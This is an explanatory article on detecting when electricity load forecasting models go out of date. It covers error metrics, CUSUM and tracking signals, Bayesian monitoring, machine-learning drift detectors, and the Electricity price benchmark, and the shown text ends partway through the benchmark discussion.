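# Detecting when a deployed forecasting model has gone out of date: the record of electricity load forecasting

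## How electricity demand is forecast and how a forecast goes out of date

Electricity load forecasting predicts load, the total demand on a grid at a given moment, in megawatts (MW). The forecasts serve mainly grid operators, which balance supply and demand across a region. Examples are PJM, in thirteen eastern and midwestern US states and the District of Columbia, and RTE, in France. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) dates the practice to the 1940s. Forecasters now rely largely on statistical and machine-learning models fitted to several years of past load.

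Every such model depends on people continuing to use electricity roughly as they did in those years. When habits, buildings or equipment change, the model's errors grow, and someone has to notice and repair it. Load forecasters are well placed to notice because meters give them the outcome, the true value of what they predicted, within hours or days. Machine-learning papers call the outcome the label.

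### What an error costs

Grids store little electricity, so generation has to match load from moment to moment. Many power plants take hours to start, so the operator must decide the day before which ones to have ready, a decision called unit commitment. In training slides, PJM (2023) lists unit commitment among the uses of its short-term forecast, along with approving requests to take plants and power lines out of service.

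A forecast that is too high leads the operator to commit more plants than it needs. Their owners still "need to be made whole", as J.T. Smith of the midwestern operator MISO put it in Tomich's *Power forecasters struggle to find grid’s ‘new normal’* (2020), and customers across the region share the cost. When a forecast is too low, the operator has to find more power at short notice. The simulation study *Analysis of the value for unit commitment of improved load forecasts* found that the operator then buys from expensive peaking plants or on the spot market. At worst, there is no more power to buy, and the operator disconnects some customers to save the rest of the grid (load shedding).

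That happened in the southeastern United States during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023), a joint report by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the bodies that set reliability standards, found that one operator's day-ahead forecast of the December 23 peak was 11.6% too low. Many operators aim for an error within 2 to 3%. Operators shed more than 5,000 MW of load over that day and the next, mainly because 90,500 MW of generation failed at the same time. But an operator who expects too little demand also schedules too few plants, and so has less to spare when some of them freeze.

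The two kinds of error therefore rarely cost the same. *Application-Driven Learning* (2021) gives a toy example in which demand is equally likely to be 0 or 2 megawatt-hours (MWh), generation costs $10 per MWh, and every missing MWh costs $100. The least-squares forecast is 1 MWh, and scheduling to it costs $60 on average. A deliberately biased forecast of 1.1 MWh lowers the average cost to $56. Some operators add a margin to their forecasts by hand for this reason. Anyone monitoring a forecast for signs of age has to know about such margins, because a consistent bias may be deliberate.

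### One day-ahead forecast, step by step

A day-ahead forecast gives the load for each hour of the next day. The French model in Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, is a good one to look inside, because its inputs are typical. There are 48 separate models, one for each half hour of the day. The model for 18:00 adds up a handful of terms:

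- calendar terms: the day of the week, summer or winter clock time, and the time of year;
- temperature, both the current value and smoothed versions that also reflect earlier weather;
- recent load: the 18:00 value of the day before and of the week before;
- a slow trend over the years.

Engineers usually fit such models to three to five years of past data, choosing the terms so that their sum comes as close as possible to the recorded load. Obst and his co-authors used a longer period, from January 2012 to August 2019.

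To forecast tomorrow's load, the model needs a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. PJM buys three temperature forecasts from different vendors and weights them by their recent performance. It forecasts load in ten zones with 15 models, including neural networks and programs that look for similar past days, and its dispatchers adjust the result by hand during their shifts. Load is most sensitive to temperature in hot weather. On PJM's hottest weekdays between July 2021 and July 2022, load changed by about 2,600 MW per degree Fahrenheit, compared with roughly 400 MW per degree where load is least sensitive to temperature. So if the temperature forecast is two degrees off on a hot day with 150,000 MW of load, the load forecast will be off by around 5,200 MW, or 3.5%, even if the load model itself has no faults.

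The forecast also has to meet a deadline. Under PJM's market manual (2025), bidding for the next day closes at 11:00 and the results are out before 13:30. Buyers' bids set the demand in that market, without PJM's load forecast. PJM uses its forecast at 14:15, when it runs a second commitment to see whether the grid needs more plants than the market has chosen. For 18:00 on a Wednesday, that run is on Tuesday, almost 28 hours ahead. PJM can commit more plants later as its forecast changes, but only those that can still start in time.

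On Wednesday the meters record the actual load, and the forecasters compare it with their forecast. PJM's team reviews its errors daily and writes an explanation of its performance every month. Hertel and colleagues warn that load measurements may take a few hours or days to arrive, and that benchmark studies, including their own, make models look better than they would in practice by assuming no delay.

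Forecasters also need a benchmark to compare the error with. A common choice is a persistence forecast, which repeats the latest comparable value. Hertel and colleagues' version repeats the load from the same hour of the last day of the same type (workday, Saturday, or Sunday or holiday). On the load of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, their best model had an error 59.6% lower than this benchmark. The gap is worth tracking over time because a week of wild weather tends to make both forecasts worse, whereas after a lasting change in behavior the benchmark recovers as soon as it has one new day of each type to copy, and an old model may not.

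### Measuring the error

Three measures recur throughout the literature. Each starts from the error in every hour, forecast minus actual load. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs and takes the average. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the actual load in that hour and averages the percentages. Take four invented hours:

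| Hour | Forecast (MW) | Actual load (MW) | Error (MW) | Size of error (% of load) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 82,000 | 80,000 | +2,000 | 2.5 |
| 12:00 | 99,000 | 100,000 | −1,000 | 1.0 |
| 18:00 | 114,000 | 120,000 | −6,000 | 5.0 |
| 22:00 | 101,000 | 100,000 | +1,000 | 1.0 |

The MAE is (2,000 + 1,000 + 6,000 + 1,000) / 4 = 2,500 MW. The squared errors add up to 42 million and average 10.5 million, so the RMSE is about 3,240 MW. The MAPE is 9.5% / 4, or about 2.4%. If the forecast had been off by 2,500 MW in every hour, the MAE would be the same but the RMSE would fall to 2,500 MW. RMSE gives extra weight to the one large evening error, which is often the kind an operator fears. MAPE is popular because it allows comparison between large and small grids. None of the three measures money, and *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (2021) argues that they therefore cannot precisely rank models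 by economic value.

All three also discard the sign of the error. In the example the errors average −1,000 MW, so the forecast ran low overall. The sign is often more useful than the size for spotting an outdated model, because unlucky weather causes errors in both directions, while a change in demand tends to push them one way. Cobb (2024), a PJM planner, reported both figures for September 2023 to February 2024. He ran the actual weather through PJM's long-term model, a procedure called a backcast, which removes weather forecast error. The daily peaks had a MAPE of 1.78% and a signed average error of +0.96%. The signed average was positive and more than half the size of the MAPE, so the model tended to over-forecast.

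### What it means for a model to be out of date

A load forecasting model takes inputs X (calendar, temperature, recent load) and estimates P(Y|X), the probability of each load Y given those inputs. The joint probability of inputs and load is P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X), and either factor can change. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, gives the standard definitions, in which covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) alone.

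An unusually hot week is a covariate shift. Temperatures run ten degrees above the normal range for the season and load rises with them, but people respond to heat as they always have, so a model that has learned the response can forecast the week well. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and load changes. If offices are empty on a mild Tuesday, for example, load can be far lower than on any of the dozens of Tuesdays in the training history with similar calendar and temperature inputs. In the first weeks of the French lockdown of 2020, the MAPE of models that normally achieve about 1% rose to about 5%.

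*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) compares day-ahead electricity prices in 2020 with those of the 2022 energy crisis, when plentiful solar output no longer reliably meant low prices. Monitoring solar output alone would not have revealed this change. Changes in the inputs can be seen before the outcome is known, but detecting a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and outcome, requires comparing forecasts with actual outcomes.

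The distinction is less clear in practice. A covariate shift does harm when it moves the inputs into a range where the model has little history. FERC's staff gave this as one reason forecasts were too low during Winter Storm Elliott, because the models lacked recent examples of such cold over a holiday weekend. How badly a model fails in these conditions depends partly on its type. Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025), in *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, point out that decision trees and nearest-neighbor methods average past loads and so can never forecast a value outside the range of their training data. Linear regressions and neural networks can forecast beyond that range, though not always accurately.

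Whether a change counts as concept drift or covariate shift also depends on the model's inputs. *Adapting to Change* (2025), a study of heating in buildings, classifies new occupants and an insulation retrofit as concept drift, and the swing between summer and winter as a change in the inputs. If the model had a reliable count of the people in each building, new occupants would also be largely a covariate shift. Much of what forecasters call concept drift is a change in something that nobody is measuring. PJM lists poor visibility into human behavior and customers' rooftop solar panels among the causes of forecast error.

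Changes also differ in pace. Ahmadi and colleagues found three patterns of drift in the electricity load of the Canadian province of Alberta. Sudden drift came with the pandemic in May 2020 and again in May 2023, when wildfires cut load by 5.2% in the northwest and 4.0% in the center. Gradual drift appeared around Calgary, where load fell by 0.3% because new rooftop solar panels slightly more than offset population growth. Recurring drift came with extreme cold. Old data are misleading after a sudden and lasting break, but data from past cold snaps remain useful because extreme cold returns.

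### How to judge a monitor

A monitor is any rule that checks a forecast and raises an alarm when something seems to have changed. An automatic monitor is called a drift detector. A monitor's detection delay is the time from the change to the first alarm, and its false alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Making the rule more sensitive shortens the delay but raises the false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 1% a day, a monitor raises an alarm about every 100 days on a model that is not out of date. Someone monitoring ten zones would get a false alarm about every ten days, if the zones' forecast errors are independent.

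PJM aims to keep its short-term forecasts within 3% of actual use, according to its *Load Forecasting Supports Reliability and Efficiency* (2024). For July 2026, Smoker and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, give an average error of 1.60% across all hours and 1.77% at the daily peak. The peak error passed 3% on seven days, which they attribute to weather that was cooler, rainier or smokier than forecast on three days and hotter on four. The 3% line is a performance target. Used as a drift alarm, it would have gone off seven times in 31 days with no sign of drift. A rule that required two such days in a row, with errors in the same direction, would have gone off twice, on July 16 and July 22. A rule that required three would not have gone off at all, but it could not detect a real change until the third day.

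An alarm also has to lead to a useful action. If the temperature forecast was at fault, retraining the load model doesn't help, and it is better to change the weights on the weather vendors. A backcast helps to show whether the fault lies in the temperature forecast or the load model. A correct alarm can also come too late to be useful. Hertel and colleagues found that a model retrained every month beat one retrained once a year, on both datasets where they tried it. An alarm that takes two months to detect a slow change adds little to monthly retraining.

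Each change has four dates: when it began, when someone noticed it, when someone understood its cause, and when the forecast was good again. Detection delay is only the time between the first two. Suppose that offices close at 08:00 on a Wednesday. Wednesday's forecast is already in use, and PJM has about six hours of new readings when it makes its 14:15 commitment for Thursday. Even a forecaster who notices the change at once could hardly have a good forecast before Thursday, and probably would not have one on Thursday either.

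The dates need not fall in that order. A dispatcher can repair the forecast by lowering it by hand before anyone knows why load has dropped. Working out the cause can be the slowest step, because the meter gives only net load, which falls both when customers leave and when they generate their own power. In one area of southern Alberta, the load on the system fell by 6.5%. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute nearly all of that drop to generators that customers had installed on their own sites, with a true loss of only about 0.5%. When a change is gradual, as with the spread of rooftop solar, even its starting date is a matter of judgment.

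## Statistical alarms for forecast errors, 1954 to 2007

Many of the rules that raise alarms on forecast errors descend from a method for inspecting factory output that the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. If a machine that fills flour bags slips slightly off its setting, an inspector who judges the bags one at a time is unlikely to notice, because each bag still weighs about the right amount. Page's method adds up the deviations from the target weight. Chance deviations mostly cancel out, while a small persistent one accumulates. A load forecast that has begun to run 1% too high every day is the same kind of problem, and forecasters borrowed the method within ten years.

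### Page's cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, requires two facts about the errors in normal times: their average and their standard deviation σ, which measures how widely they scatter. Each day the monitor subtracts the average from the new error and divides by σ. The result, z, is the day's error in units of ordinary scatter. Two running totals start at zero, one for forecasts that are too high and one for forecasts that are too low:

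high(t) = max(0, high(t−1) + z(t) − k)

low(t) = max(0, low(t−1) − z(t) − k)

The alarm goes off when either total passes a threshold, h. Subtracting the allowance, k, from both totals every day keeps ordinary ups and downs from accumulating. Neither total can fall below zero, so a long run of good days can't offset later errors and hide a problem.

The best allowance, k, depends on the size of change the forecaster most wants to catch. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommend k = δ/2 for a shift of δ standard deviations, because no other chart with the same interval between false alarms detects that shift with a shorter average delay. The formula comes from comparing two explanations of each reading, one in which the average of z is still 0 and one in which it has moved to δ. If the errors are normally distributed, the logarithm of the ratio of the second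 probability to the first is δz − δ²/2, or δ(z − δ/2), so adding up z − δ/2 adds up the evidence for the shift. The usual default is k = 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation.

A common variant, the Page-Hinkley test, does not need the normal average in advance. It compares each reading, usually the size of the error, with the average of all readings so far, subtracts an allowance, and adds the result to a running total. The alarm goes off when the total rises more than a threshold above its lowest point to date. If the average were fixed, the test would be the same as Page's one-sided total. Because the average includes every reading, it gradually moves toward the new level after a change. Suppose 30 ordinary days are followed by a lasting rise of one standard deviation, and the allowance is 0.5. Ignoring random variation, the total grows more slowly each day and stops growing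 after another 30 days, when it is about 5.5 above its lowest point. An alarm with a threshold of 6 would never go off. The test is therefore weak at detecting changes that come early in a record.

### A worked example

Forecasts of French load had an RMSE of 1,085 MW in ordinary times and 3,005 MW on the first two days of the March 2020 lockdown. If σ is 1,085 MW and the forecast runs a steady 3,005 MW too high, the error is 2.77σ every day. After subtracting the allowance of 0.5σ, the total for over-forecasts grows by 2.27σ a day. It reaches 4.54σ after two days and 6.81σ after three, so an alarm with a threshold of 5σ goes off on the third day.

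This calculation is an illustration and does not use a real monitor's record. An RMSE includes both a steady bias and the scatter around it, so the true bias on those two days was probably smaller than 3,005 MW. On the other hand, the RMSE covers errors at every time of day, and a monitor that used each day's average error would divide by a smaller σ.

*XCHART Statement*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package, tabulates the average run length for such settings, meaning the expected number of readings before an alarm. The rows below for k and h come from that table. The last row is for a plain rule that raises an alarm whenever a single error exceeds 3σ in either direction, and its values follow from the normal distribution.

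| Rule | No change | Shift of 0.5σ | Shift of 1σ | Shift of 2.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25, h = 8 | 368 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 26.6 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 3.1 |
| k = 0.5, h = 6 | 1,277 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| k = 1, h = 2.5 | 358 | 67.8 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| Any error above 3σ | 370 | 155 | 44 | 3.2 |

With one reading a day, the settings of the French example give a false alarm about every 465 days (15 months). On average, a shift of 2.5σ takes 3.1 days to detect and one of 3σ takes 2.6, which agrees with the three days in the example. A shift of half a standard deviation, about 540 MW in the French case, takes 38 days. That shift equals the allowance, so the total has no tendency to rise and reaches the alarm threshold of 5 only through chance fluctuations.

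Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 costs one extra day on a large shift and 25 on a small one, and it makes false alarms more than seven times rarer. Sudden large breaks are easy to catch with almost any of these settings. The plain 3σ rule is nearly as fast as CUSUM on a shift of 2.5σ, and Page's method earns its keep on the small ones, where it is about four times as fast. Even then the forecaster waits more than five weeks. (The plain rule would have missed the French example altogether, since a steady 2.77σ never passes 3σ. In practice, scatter around the bias would soon have taken some day over the line.)

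The table gives delays as numbers of readings, whatever the interval between them. A monitor that receives French errors every half hour reaches 465 readings in less than ten days. But switching from daily to half-hourly readings does not shorten every delay by a factor of 48, because errors half an hour apart are far from independent.

### Tracking signals for routine forecasts

By the early 1960s, companies were using computers to forecast demand for thousands of stock items, and nobody could look at every forecast. Most of these systems used exponential smoothing, which sets the next forecast equal to the last one plus a fraction α of the last error. Robert G. Brown, who popularized the method, and D. W. Trigg, in a paper of 1964, each gave it a cheap automatic check, known as a tracking signal. Both divide some measure of bias by the mean absolute deviation (MAD), a smoothed average of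 the size of the errors:

MAD(t) = α × |e(t)| + (1 − α) × MAD(t−1)

Brown's signal divides the sum of all past errors by the MAD, while Trigg's divides a smoothed error by the MAD. The smoothed error is E(t) = α × e(t) + (1 − α) × E(t−1). The absolute value of Trigg's signal always lies between 0 and 1, and it approaches 1 when all recent errors have the same sign. Baylor University's *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* gives the usual limits as 0.5 for α = 0.1 and 0.74 for α = 0.2. Brown's version is still in commercial use. SAP's business software documentation, *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, describes a system that divides the error total by the MAD and compares the result with a limit for each article in stock.

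*CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes* (Gardner, 1985) compared Brown's cumulative sum of errors with Trigg's smoothed-error signal on 1,000 simulated series, each with a steady level for 20 periods and then a sudden step up. Gardner set the limits so that both signals gave a false alarm about every 100 periods. With both smoothing constants at 0.1, Brown's sum took 18.1 periods on average to detect a step of half a standard deviation, and Trigg's signal took 56.9. For steps of three standard deviations, Trigg's signal was about one period faster, at 2.7 against 3.6. The gap for mid-sized steps grew when the forecast adapted faster. With α = 0.3 in the forecast, Brown's sum detected a step of 1.5 standard deviations in 4.8 periods on average, and Trigg's signal took 14.7.

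This happens because the forecast moves toward the new level after the step. If α is 0.1 and demand jumps by 100 units, the successive errors are 100, 90, 81 and so on. Their sum approaches 1,000 and stays there, but their smoothed average climbs to about 39 after ten periods and then sinks back toward zero. For a step of half a standard deviation, the peak is only about half of the limit that Gardner used, so the alarm goes off only if random errors push the signal over it. The signal usually sinks back before the forecast has caught up with the data.

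A load model whose inputs include yesterday's and last week's load behaves similarly. Its errors shrink as days from after the change enter those inputs, though the model may still be wrong about how load responds to temperature. A monitor that gives most weight to the latest errors can then stop raising an alarm.

Brown's sum can give false alarms when used outside inventory control. In exponential smoothing, each error moves the forecast by α times its size, so the sum of the errors always equals the forecast's net change since the start, divided by α. While demand stays near one level, the sum stays near zero. In a regression model that engineers refit once a year, daily errors don't adjust the forecast between refits. Even if those errors are independent and unbiased, their sum follows a random walk, and after 100 days its standard deviation is 10 times that of a single day's error. The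 sum eventually crosses any fixed limit, even if demand has not changed. Page's allowance counters this growth, and a load forecaster who copies a tracking signal from inventory software should add one.

Gardner preferred the sum for expensive or fast-selling items, where even small changes call for action, and the smoothed error for the rest, to spare staff from reviewing trivial alarms. Both signals sometimes need a manual reset after freak errors, the sum more often. Three years later, *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) reached a different ranking. It argues that earlier measures of performance were inadequate and that published limits can give false alarm rates far from the advertised ones. On its own criteria, the smoothed error is substantially better than the sum. A third comparison, *The performance of tracking signals and control charts in process monitoring*, ranked methods by the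 probability of catching a step early instead of by average delay. A plain limit on each individual error performed best, whatever the size of the step.

These disagreements are partly about what a monitor is for. Two rules can have the same average delay even though one almost never raises an alarm in the first two days after a change. A grid operator scheduling power plants for tomorrow cares mostly about those two days. Someone looking for the effect of new rooftop solar panels can wait a month and would accept a slower initial response in return for fewer false alarms.

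Harrison and Davies introduced CUSUM to demand forecasting in *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques* (1964), the same year as Trigg's signal. They distinguished between using CUSUM to detect a change in demand itself, where demand is fairly steady, and using it to show that the forecasting system no longer copes, where demand changes often. They also studied how to tell a change in the level of demand from a change in its trend, since the two need different corrections.

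The shape of the running total of errors helps distinguish a constant error from a growing one. If a forecast is 500 MW too high every day, the total rises in a straight line and reaches 5,000 MW after ten days. If the error starts at 100 MW and grows by 100 MW a day, the total after ten days is almost the same, 5,500 MW, but the line curves upward because 4,000 MW of it came in the last five days. Closed offices would produce something like the straight line, and the spread of rooftop solar would produce something like the curve, though far more slowly. Daily load errors are scattered, so the difference can take a long time to show.

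### Bayesian monitoring and human intervention

The rules described so far raise an alarm but do not repair the model. Harrison later worked with Mike West on forecasting models that could do both. A Bayesian forecasting model estimates the current level of demand, with a stated uncertainty, and updates the estimate with each new reading. Its forecast is a full probability distribution, so the forecaster can calculate how surprising a reading is. West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, used this to detect and reject outliers automatically, and to adapt the model after abrupt changes.

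The monitor compares the working model with an alternative that allows for something having gone wrong. The slides *Detection of Structural Change in Dynamic Linear Models* give the formulas. The Bayes factor B(t) is the probability of the latest reading under the working model, divided by its probability under the alternative. A cumulative version gathers evidence over several readings:

L(t) = B(t) × min(1, L(t−1))

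A low value of B counts against the working model. Suppose the alternative model has the same forecast and three times the standard deviation. For a reading z standard deviations from the forecast, B = 3 × exp(−0.444 z²). The French error of 2.77σ gives about 0.10, so the reading is ten times as probable under the alternative. Oakley (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models*, a thesis on monitoring kidney function after heart surgery, set the alarm threshold at about 0.135. With that threshold, the French error would set off the alarm on the first day. There would also be a false alarm at least every 120 days or so on average, because any single error beyond 2.64σ is enough to set it off.

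This choice of alternative can also miss a steady bias, because any monitor is best at finding the kind of change it was set up to detect. A steady bias of 1.5σ gives B = 1.10 every day, so L stays at 1.10 and no evidence against the model builds up, although a CUSUM with the default settings would raise an alarm after about six days. If the alternative is instead a model with a shifted average, the cumulative Bayes factor becomes Page's total, apart from a change of scale. *A Bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums* (1994) develops this connection and describes a one-sided CUSUM as, in many cases, a sequence of sequential probability ratio tests, which take readings one at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough.

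A single unusual reading can be an outlier, a change of level or the start of a new trend, and that reading alone is not enough to tell which. For one of Oakley's patients, the model could not distinguish between an outlier and a real change at hour 71 until the next hour's measurement came in. A monitor that checks electricity load daily would have to wait a day.

The repair is to raise the model's uncertainty about the level of load. If that uncertainty is a fifth of the scatter of individual readings, the model gives a new forecast error a weight of 0.2² / (0.2² + 1), or about 4%. After a reading 3,000 MW below forecast, it lowers its level by about 115 MW. If the uncertainty is raised to twice the scatter, the weight becomes 2² / (2² + 1), or 80%, and the same reading lowers the level by 2,400 MW. The forecast will also follow chance variation too closely for a few days.

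A forecaster who knows about a coming change can adjust the model before any reading arrives. *Subjective intervention in formal models* (1989) argues that the people using a model are part of the forecasting system and must be able to feed in what they know about events beyond the model's form, and it gives a formal method for doing so in advance. If the government announces on Monday that offices will close on Wednesday, the forecaster can lower the expected level for Wednesday and widen the uncertainty around it, without waiting for an alarm to detect the change. The method helps only with changes that someone knows about. Its accuracy also depends on the forecaster's guess, though wide uncertainty lets the first readings correct a bad guess quickly.

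### Detectors from machine learning

Statisticians wrote these rules for people supervising a process. In the 2000s, machine-learning researchers wanted detectors for long streams of data that could trigger retraining without human help. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) describes the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which monitors a classifier, a model whose answers are simply right or wrong. After i answers, p is the share that were wrong and s = √(p(1 − p)/i) is its standard deviation. The detector stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s. The threshold for declaring drift is the stored p plus three times the stored s. Once drift is declared, the model retrains using only the examples since the warning, so the two thresholds together determine how much old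 data it discards. If the error falls back after a warning without reaching the drift threshold, the model does not retrain.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets. With a neural network, it cut the final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2% on one dataset with abrupt changes, but only from 23.3% to 22.5% on the dataset with gradual change. On census data from a single date, where no drift should exist, it raised no alarms. On Australian electricity prices, the error rate in the last week of the data was 19.9% with DDM and 23.5% for a model trained on the whole record. Nobody knows when or whether the price pattern changed, so this test could not measure how long DDM took to detect a change.

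To use DDM on load, a forecaster has to turn each error into a hit or a miss, for example by counting any day with an error above 3% as a miss. This discards the error's size and sign. DDM also reacts more slowly as the record grows, because it averages the miss rate over all days since the last reset. Suppose that 5% of days are normally misses, and that the forecast then breaks and every day is a miss. After 100 normal days, the alarm goes off on the fifth bad day. After 400 it goes off on the ninth, and after 1,600 on the 18th.

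ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this slowdown. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, keep a window of recent readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After each new reading, the algorithm considers ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, which need not be equal halves. If the two averages differ by more than a limit, it drops the older part. For parts of n₀ and n₁ readings out of n, the limit is

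ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

δ is the false alarm rate the user is willing to accept. Bifet and Gavaldà proved bounds on false alarms and on missed changes. The limit is wide when either part is short and narrows as readings accumulate. The user does not have to guess in advance how fast the stream will change, and the window grows while the stream is stable. Bifet and Gavaldà also gave a version that needs much less memory and computing time.

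With δ = 0.002, a common setting in software, ADWIN detects the total failure in the DDM example on the eighth bad day after 100 or 400 ordinary days, and on the ninth after 1,600. The guarantee makes it slow to detect smaller changes. If the share of misses rises from 5% to 15%, the difference between the averages is 0.1, and the formula requires more than 700 days of new data, however long the earlier record is. ADWIN also raises an alarm when a forecast improves.

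In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) replaced the alarm with a probability distribution. After each reading, their algorithm calculates the probability that the last change happened one reading ago, two readings ago, and so on. For each possible time since the last change, it works out how well the readings since then predict the new one, then allows for that time either growing by one reading or resetting to zero. The user supplies the expected frequency of changes. The method assumes that the parameters before and after a change are independent, which suits load poorly. After a lockdown, people still switch on heating when it turns cold, and a forecaster would want to keep that part of the model.

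Some detectors do not use the outcome and instead compare the distribution of the inputs in two periods. KSWIN, a later example from 2020, applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to a recent window and a sample of older readings. The test compares the share of readings below each value in the two sets and finds the largest gap. If 70% of recent temperatures and 40% of older ones were below 10 °C, the gap at that point is 0.30. With 30 readings in each set and a false alarm probability of 0.5% per check, the largest gap has to exceed about 0.45 to raise an alarm. Because the test needs only inputs, it can run on tomorrow's temperature forecast.

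On a grid, comparing temperatures with last season's sets off an alarm every spring and autumn, even if the forecasts remain accurate, and it misses concept drift, such as offices being empty on a mild Tuesday. Forecasters can apply the same test to the forecast errors instead, but then they have to wait for the actual load.

### Why load errors break the rules

The textbook rules for checking errors assume that each error is independent of the one before, and most also assume that errors in normal times have the same spread all year. Load errors satisfy neither assumption. If an evening turns out colder than forecast and load at 18:00 is 2,000 MW above the forecast, load at 19:00 will very likely be above its forecast too.

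If errors one hour apart have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional hour, a day's 24 errors estimate the average error about as precisely as two independent errors would. Over longer stretches, the sum of the errors varies more than four times as widely as it would if they were independent. A CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 465 readings on average will give them far more often, and each will look convincing because it comes with a long run of errors in one direction.

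The spread of the errors also varies by season, as does load's sensitivity to temperature. Suppose that σ is 1,085 MW over the whole year but only 700 MW in spring. A new bias of 700 MW in April is one standard deviation for the season, but a monitor that uses the yearly figure counts it as 0.65. After subtracting the allowance of 0.5, the monitor adds 0.15 a day to its total instead of 0.5, so the total takes 35 days to pass a threshold of 5 instead of about ten. In winter the same monitor raises false alarms on days when the errors are large but normal for the season.

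The simplest way to reduce correlation between errors is to check less often, using either one average error per day or a separate total for each half hour of the day, compared only with the same half hour on other days. Errors a day apart are less alike than errors an hour apart. Some correlation remains, since unusual weather can last several days and a holiday week affects every day in it.

A forecaster who wants to keep the hourly readings can model the correlation between successive errors and monitor the remainders. With a correlation of 0.9, each remainder is the error minus 0.9 times the previous one. The remainders are roughly independent, so the published tables apply to them, but the subtraction removes most of a lasting bias. A sudden bias of 2.77σ appears as a remainder of 6.4 standard deviations in its first hour, and of only 0.64 in every hour after that. A change that comes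 in over a whole morning, as it does when some offices close and others stay open, produces no single large remainder.

The usual way to handle the seasons is to divide errors by a σ that fits the time of year. Taking σ from the last 30 days is convenient but risky, because the errors after a change soon raise it. Two weeks into a break like the French one, with 14 of the 30 days at an RMSE of 3,005 MW and 16 at 1,085, the 30-day figure is 2,200 MW. An error of 3,005 MW, which was 2.77σ on the first day, is now 1.37σ. Tracking signals have the same flaw, since the MAD in the denominator also rises after a change. A σ from the same months of earlier years avoids the problem if those years are still representative.

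Published limits are unreliable under these conditions. It is safer to run the monitor over several years of the forecast's past errors, in their original order, and raise the threshold until the number of alarms is tolerable. Shuffling the errors would destroy the correlation and make the monitor look better than it is. The estimated alarm rate is still rough, because at one alarm every 15 months, several years of errors produce only a handful of alarms. Those years may also include real changes that nobody noticed at the time.

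In *Incremental Adaptive Time Series Prediction for Power Demand Forecasting*, Vrablecová, Rozinajová and Bou Ezzeddine judged that they could assume nothing about the distribution of their forecast errors on Slovak smart-meter data, because so many outside factors affect demand. They tried several tests that need no such assumption, but the tests detected some changes too late and raised some alarms when the errors had only become less scattered, which is an improvement. So they instead used a limit from power distribution, where the gap between the electricity a distributor contracts for and the amount its customers use should stay within 5% a day. When the absolute errors of the past day add up to more than 5% of that day's consumption, their system re-estimates two of the model's parameters from the last two weeks of data.

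The rule needed 55% fewer updates on average than rebuilding the model from scratch every day, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The rule has no stated false alarm rate, and it ignores the sign of the error. The forecasting model uses no weather data, so a sudden heatwave can trigger the rule as easily as a change in people's habits.

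## Electricity benchmarks and forecasting competitions, 1999 to 2017

Many researchers who built drift detectors in the 2000s tested them on the same record of Australian electricity prices. Power engineers got their own shared test in 2012, when a series of public load forecasting competitions began. The two groups worked mostly apart, but both scored entries on accuracy, and neither recorded how long a model took to detect a change.

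### The New South Wales price data

Michael Harries described the data in a 1999 technical report for the University of New South Wales. The public record, *electricity* (Harries, Gama and Bifet, 2014), covers 45,312 half-hours from May 7, 1996 to December 5, 1998. The inputs are the date, the day of the week, the time of day, the price and demand in New South Wales, the price and demand in neighboring Victoria, and the scheduled transfer of electricity between the two states. The label to predict is UP when the New South Wales price is above its average over the last 24 hours and DOWN when it is below. Researchers often describe the task as predicting whether the price will rise or fall, which is a little misleading because a price falling from the evening peak is still labeled UP until it drops below that average.

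Tests on these data usually follow a test-then-train procedure. The model predicts the label for one half-hour, then receives the correct label and updates itself before predicting the next. If a model scores higher with a drift detector than without one, researchers credit the detector with finding drift. Gama and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they introduced DDM. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) did the same with a detector that monitors a smoothed error rate. The detector clearly raised the accuracy of both classifiers they tried, but they could not tell whether it was catching abrupt changes or the build-up of gradual drift.

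### Repeating the last answer

Drift detectors tested on the Electricity benchmark may not have been finding changes at all. In *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, Žliobaitė (2013) counted more than 40 experiments on the data, then tried a rule that uses no model and predicts that the next label will be the same as the current one. The rule was right 85.3% of the time. Of the 17 published results for adaptive methods that Žliobaitė collected, 11 were lower. The highest, 89.6%, was for the Drift Detection Method (DDM) on only part of the data. Žliobaitė also ran ten adaptive methods from a standard software library, and only two beat the rule, with 88.6% and 86.7%. DDM scored 82.7%.

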